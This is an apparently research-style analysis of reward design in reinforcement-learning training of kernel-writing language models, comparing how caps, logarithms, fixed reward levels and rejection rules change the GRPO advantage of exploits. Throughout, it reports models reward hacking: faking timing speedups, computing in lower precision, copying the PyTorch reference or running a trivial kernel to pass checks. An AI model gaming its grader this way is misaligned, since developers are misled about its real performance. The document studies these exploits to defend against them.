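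The audit results also bear on how a harness should score the exploits it detects. MusaCoder treats an implausibly fast kernel like any other hard failure, while iCoder-27B's reward ranks detected exploits below every failure. The LeetCode runs support the lower ranking, and they suggest that with the division, a small gap between the rewards for exploits and ordinary failures can be enough. But the reliable check in those runs identified hacks almost by definition, while kernel harnesses miss some exploits.

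The effect of a cap remains untested. In these studies, no exploit let a model raise its reward without limit by reporting a larger number, as a model writing kernels can by reporting a shorter time. Only Wang varied the size of a false reward, and always with the division on. A direct test would be to train the same model four times on kernel tasks with a known timing flaw, with and without a cap and with and without the division, and count the exploits in each run.

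## The same exploit scored under each reward

The projects use different tasks, bonuses and penalties, so their published figures don't show which design rewards an exploit least. Scoring one invented group of answers under every design allows a direct comparison. The group has 16 answers to the same task. Ten fail, five are genuine kernels that run twice as fast as the reference, and one is an exploit that passes the gate with a false speedup of 100x.

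The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The ten failures compile but fail every test, and timing noise is zero.
- Each project samples 16 answers and allows one attempt per answer. The standard deviation covers the full group, with no small constant added.
- All speedups refer to the same baseline, so a 2x kernel passes both of CUDA Agent's thresholds.
- MusaCoder's harness rejects speedups above 20x. Its speed bonus has a weight of 1 and stops growing at 3x. No other project's checks catch the exploit.
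- Dr. Kernel's reward omits the profiling share, and CUDAPERF's omits the structural score.
- CUDA-L1 appears twice because its paper doesn't specify which samples set the clip. The first version uses the group itself. The second uses a wider pool with two failures for every honest kernel and no exploits.

| Design | Rewards: failure, honest, exploit | Honest, GRPO | Exploit, GRPO | Honest, mean only | Exploit, mean only |
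|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0, 2.3, 100.3 | −0.19 | +3.87 | −4.69 | +93.31 |
| Kevin with the ratio capped at 3 | 0, 2.3, 3.3 | +1.13 | +1.95 | +1.38 | +2.38 |
| CUDA-L1, group statistics | −0.29, −0.20, 1.50 | −0.13 | +3.86 | −0.05 | +1.65 |
| CUDA-L1, wider pool | −0.71, 1.41, 1.50 | +1.28 | +1.36 | +1.32 | +1.41 |
| CUDA Agent | −1, 3, 3 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +2.50 | +2.50 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0, 3, 4 | +1.17 | +1.81 | +1.81 | +2.81 |
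| CUDAPERF | −2, 1, 4 | +0.92 | +2.56 | +1.69 | +4.69 |
| AMDKernelVault | 0.4, 1.78, 2.9 | +0.99 | +2.40 | +0.79 | +1.91 |
| MusaCoder | −1, 2, −1 | +1.48 | −0.67 | +2.06 | −0.94 |
| Correctness only | 0, 1, 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.63 | +0.63 |

AMDKernelVault trains without the division, so the last two columns show the figures that apply to it. Dr. Kernel's leave-one-out advantages are 1.93 for an honest kernel and 3.00 for the exploit, slightly larger than its mean-only ones. CUDA Agent trains with PPO, so its row shows the advantages its reward levels would produce under group scoring. The designs use different reward scales, so the mean-only figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

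Without a cap, Kevin's reward makes training discourage kernels that really are twice as fast, but a cap of 3 makes training reinforce them again. CUDA-L1's clip does the same only if its statistics come from outside the group.

The exploit still earns at least as much as an honest kernel in every row except MusaCoder's. Under caps, logarithms and fixed levels, a higher measured speedup never lowers the reward, so a kernel that measures 100x can tie with one that measures 2x but can't score below it. Rejection can put the exploit last because it allows a higher measured speedup to lower the reward.

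### What keeps honest kernels above zero

Suppose a group of N answers contains n failures with reward f and k exploits with reward e, and the rest are honest kernels with reward h. The distance of an honest kernel from the group mean follows from:

N · (h − mean) = n · (h − f) − k · (e − h)

The first term is what honest kernels gain by scoring higher than failures, and the second is what they lose by scoring lower than exploits. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the result but not its sign.

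In the invented group, the first term under Kevin's reward is 10 × 2.3, or 23. The second is 1 with a cap and 98 without one. Without a cap, honest kernels fall below zero once the false speedup exceeds 25x. A logarithm can prevent this without a cap. If the base-2 logarithm replaced the ratio in Kevin's formula, the two terms would be 13 and 5.6. AMDKernelVault's squared logarithm would not prevent it without a cap, because the terms would be 13.8 and 16.2.

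A cap stops helping when no kernel in the group fails. The formula's first term is then zero, and any reward that gives the exploit a higher score than the honest kernels puts them below the mean. With 15 honest 2x kernels and one exploit, standard GRPO gives each honest kernel an advantage of −0.26 and the exploit +3.87, with or without a cap of 3. Groups like this become more common as a model improves.

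The cap also loses its effect as exploits become more common. In the original group, the five honest kernels have a combined advantage of 5.65, against 1.95 for the exploit, so training mostly reinforces the honest kernels. But the exploit has the largest advantage of any single answer, so training can make it more common. In a group with one failure, five honest kernels and ten exploits, the capped reward gives each honest kernel an advantage of −0.57 and each exploit +0.61. Fixed levels avoid this problem when the honest kernels have already reached the top level, because the second term is then zero.

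### The same group with a false 2.5x

Many exploits, such as computing in lower precision than the task allows, produce measured speedups much smaller than 100x. The next table replaces the false 100x speedup with a false 2.5x and leaves the other 15 answers unchanged. All advantages are calculated using standard GRPO.

| Design | Honest 2x | False 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin, with or without a cap of 3 | +1.21 | +1.64 |
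| CUDA-L1, group statistics | +1.24 | +1.54 |
| CUDA-L1, wider pool | +1.28 | +1.36 |
| CUDA Agent | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Dr. Kernel | +1.23 | +1.57 |
| CUDAPERF | +1.25 | +1.47 |
| AMDKernelVault | +1.22 | +1.62 |
| MusaCoder | +1.23 | +1.57 |
| Correctness only | +1.29 | +1.29 |

The cap of 3 and MusaCoder's rejection rule have no effect here. The exploit now has a positive advantage in every row. AMDKernelVault's formula is nearly linear in this range, so the result hardly differs from Kevin's raw ratio. CUDAPERF's logarithm narrows the exploit's lead somewhat, but it narrows the lead of a genuine 2.5x kernel by the same amount.

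A lower cap would help against small false speedups. If the cap in Kevin's formula were 2, the exploit and the legitimate kernels would tie at 1.29, but the model would also get no extra reward for making a 2x kernel faster.

### An exploit that works nine times in ten

In the examples so far, the exploit has always passed the correctness gate, and the group has also contained honest kernels that passed. During training, the exploit has a greater advantage because an honest attempt often fails, while a known exploit usually works.

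Suppose an exploit passes the gate 90% of the time and reaches the cap, while an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and runs at 2x. Under Kevin's formula with a cap of 3, their average rewards are:

- exploit: 0.9 × 3.3 = 2.97
- honest attempt: 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46

Without the cap, the exploit's reward would average 90.3. The cap cuts that by 97%, but the exploit still averages more than six times the reward of honest attempts. Even honest attempts that always produced a 2x kernel would average only 2.3.

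A 20% success rate at 2x is a high estimate for the smaller models in these projects. In the evaluation by Baronio and colleagues, 6% of Kevin's eight-turn trajectories contained a correct kernel that reached 1.5x, up from 1% for its base model. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. Kernel 14B reached 2x on 2.1% of Level 2 attempts after training.

Low success rates also discourage ambitious honest kernels. Baronio and colleagues suggest that their one-attempt model produced few fast kernels because it favoured correctness over risky approaches. An exploit can produce a high reported speedup without the risk of writing a difficult kernel.

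If a caught exploit earns 0, the harness must catch 99.5% of working exploits under the uncapped reward before honest attempts earn as much on average as attempts at the exploit. With the cap of 3, it must catch 84.5%. With a reward for correctness alone, it must still catch 78%, because the exploit passes so much more often than honest attempts do. No cap on the speedup can bring the requirement below 78% in this example.

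Setting the reward for a caught exploit below the reward for failure helps more. With the cap of 3, catching 42% of exploits is enough if a caught exploit earns −3.3, which is as far below the reward for failure as an uncaught exploit's reward is above it. Li and colleagues say CUDA-L1's code checker catches over 60% of hacks. If its misses are random, it would exceed the 42% but fall short of the 84.5%.

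### Reward capping in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), published nine years before Kevin, Dario Amodei and colleagues include capping the reward in a list of ten possible remedies for reward hacking. They write that a cap can prevent "extreme low-probability, high-payoff strategies" but can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

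The next table uses the invented group to illustrate both halves of the argument. The exploit is now an attempt that sometimes fails, earning 0 when it does, and the other 15 answers stay the same. The table gives the attempt's average advantage under Kevin's reward.

| Training | Works 1 time in 100 | Works 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only, no cap | +0.22 | +83.91 |
| Mean only, cap of 3 | −0.69 | +2.07 |
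| Standard GRPO, no cap | −0.63 | +3.41 |
| Standard GRPO, cap of 3 | −0.65 | +1.69 |

If training only subtracts the mean, it encourages the rare exploit without a cap and discourages it with one, as Amodei and colleagues would predict. It encourages the dependable exploit either way. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which has much of the effect of a cap here. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87, so the rare exploit is discouraged even without a cap.

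This protection depends on some of the honest kernels in the group passing. If the other 15 answers always fail, even an exploit that works one time in a hundred has a positive average advantage, with or without a cap.

Most exploits found in kernel training are reliable, like the robot with its eyes closed. CUDA-L1's timing exploit worked reliably and appeared in a third of the early kernels. Copying the PyTorch reference is just as reliable and requires no false speedup. Timing noise is less reliable because it rarely produces large false readings.

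Amodei and colleagues add that a designer may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. This matters for multi-turn training. In *AMDKernelVault*, the total for a three-turn attempt weights the turns by 1, 0.6 and 0.36. An exploit that reaches the cap of 2.9 in every turn earns 5.68, while one that appears only in the last turn, after two failures to compile, earns 1.04. Because the cap applies to each turn, the model gains from finding the exploit early and repeating it. In Dr. Kernel's training, where later turns carry no discount, exploits that reach the cap in three turns can bring the first turn's return close to 15.

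Scoring an attempt by its best turn would remove the reward for repetition. Baronio and colleagues tested a version of this for Kevin, though for a different reason, and it did better over a small number of turns than the discounted sum they eventually chose. MusaCoder's second training stage comes closer to capping the total, because its weights of 0.75 and 0.25 sum to 1. Only the bonus for early success can raise the total above the limit for a single kernel.

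Several other remedies that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 also appear in kernel training. CUDA-L1's checking model resembles their proposed reward agent, which looks for ways the system might be cheating. Its use of a second GPU is a form of their suggestion to combine several rewards, including different physical implementations of the same one. They warned that some bad behaviour could affect all of these rewards together, as a timing exploit does on two GPUs running the same harness. Their plainest suggestion was careful engineering. CUDA-L1's corrected timer is an example and, unlike a cap, it removes the false speedup itself.

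Baronio and colleagues write that hacking emerges where a task exceeds a model's ability, citing the 2016 paper. That paper also predicts, in its section on reward hacking, that the problem will grow as agents and environments become more complex. These claims are compatible. A weak model may cheat because its honest attempts get almost no reward, while a strong one can find exploits a weak one would miss. Getting better at writing kernels reduces the incentive to cheat that comes from failing honestly, but it doesn't make the harness harder to fool.

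### Rewarding correctness alone

A reward that ignores speed is the limiting case of every cap. *AutoTriton* (2025) describes a model trained with such a reward using standard GRPO. An answer earns 1 if a rule-based check recognizes it as Triton code and it passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. A false 100x speedup earns nothing extra because the reward does not include timing.

In the invented group, AutoTriton's correctness-only reward gives the same GRPO advantages as CUDA Agent's levels, because every passing kernel reaches the top level. The two rewards differ only for slower kernels, which only CUDA Agent's levels rank by speed.

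Removing speed from the reward makes the simplest hacks score better relative to genuine kernels. Kevin's formula gives 1.3 to a copy of the reference and 2.3 to a genuine kernel that runs twice as fast. AutoTriton's reward ignores speed, so a copy that gets past the Triton check scores as high as the best kernel the model could write.

The check was supposed to stop the model from returning simpler PyTorch code, but Liu and colleagues still measured a 10% hacking rate on Level 1. *TritonRL* (2025), which describes a competing model, reports that stricter checks cut AutoTriton's apparent correctness from 87% to 57% on Level 1 and from 94% to 1% on Level 2.

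These results probably reflect different definitions of a genuine answer. Liu and colleagues require a Triton kernel to run, and by that standard AutoTriton matched the reference's speed on 30.6% of Level 2 attempts. A program can meet their requirement by running one trivial kernel and leaving the main work to PyTorch. They also criticize *TritonRL* for relying on a language model's judgement, which they consider imprecise. Under either standard, a model trained with no reward for speed still learned to pass the gate without doing the intended work.

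As expected, ignoring speed in the reward also leads to fewer fast kernels. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, only 9.2% of AutoTriton's Level 2 attempts reached a 1.2x speedup, compared with 25.6% for Dr. Kernel 14B. The models also differ in size, training data and number of turns, so the reward explains only part of the gap.

Some projects that reward speed also have a training stage where every passing kernel counts equally. CUDA-L1's second stage trains the model on its own successful kernels without comparing them with a baseline. Li and colleagues found this more stable than subtracting a baseline, possibly because most answers were failures and subtraction would have produced many negative updates. An exploit in this stage can't make an honest kernel's update negative, but it counts as much as an honest kernel. *CUDA Agent* describes a similar step before the main training, which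 keeps attempts with any positive reward and then filters out inefficient or invalid behaviour. An exploit that passes these filters enters the training data before the reward levels have any effect.

### What each bound is meant to do

For each project, the next table compares the stated purpose of the transform with the part of the reward it limits and the most relevant evidence the project reports.

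| Project | Stated purpose | What it limits | Nearest evidence on exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | None | Nothing | Examples of hacks, without rates |
| CUDA-L1 | Hacking | Standardized reward, before GRPO normalizes again | Share of timing exploits before the timer fix |
| CUDA Agent | Outliers and bias towards easy tasks | Whole reward | Speed with levels and with the raw ratio |
| Dr. Kernel | Timing errors | Speedup ratio, in each turn | Hacking rate with the check on |
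| MusaCoder | Hacking and anomalous speedups | Speed bonus, plus rejection of implausible speedups | None |
| CUDAPERF | Outliers and unstable training | Logarithm of the speedup, before adding the structural score | None |
| AMDKernelVault | Timing noise | Speed bonus, in each turn | Low sensitivity rating for the cap, based on noise |

The projects that cite noise or outliers have the better case for a cap, and CUDA Agent's levels also address the bias towards easy tasks. CUDA-L1's clip falls furthest short of its purpose, since it is supposed to reduce hacking but barely lowers the exploit's advantage when that is computed with group statistics.

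*MusaCoder* separates the two jobs more clearly. Its cap limits the influence of high speedups, while its legality checks and plausibility rule are meant to stop the model from earning reward for kernels that skip work or manipulate timing.

None of these projects measured exploit rates with and without its transform. CUDA Agent's ablation came closest, and its developers could still get some evidence without another training run by inspecting the kernels from both versions for exploits and timing them again with a stricter harness.
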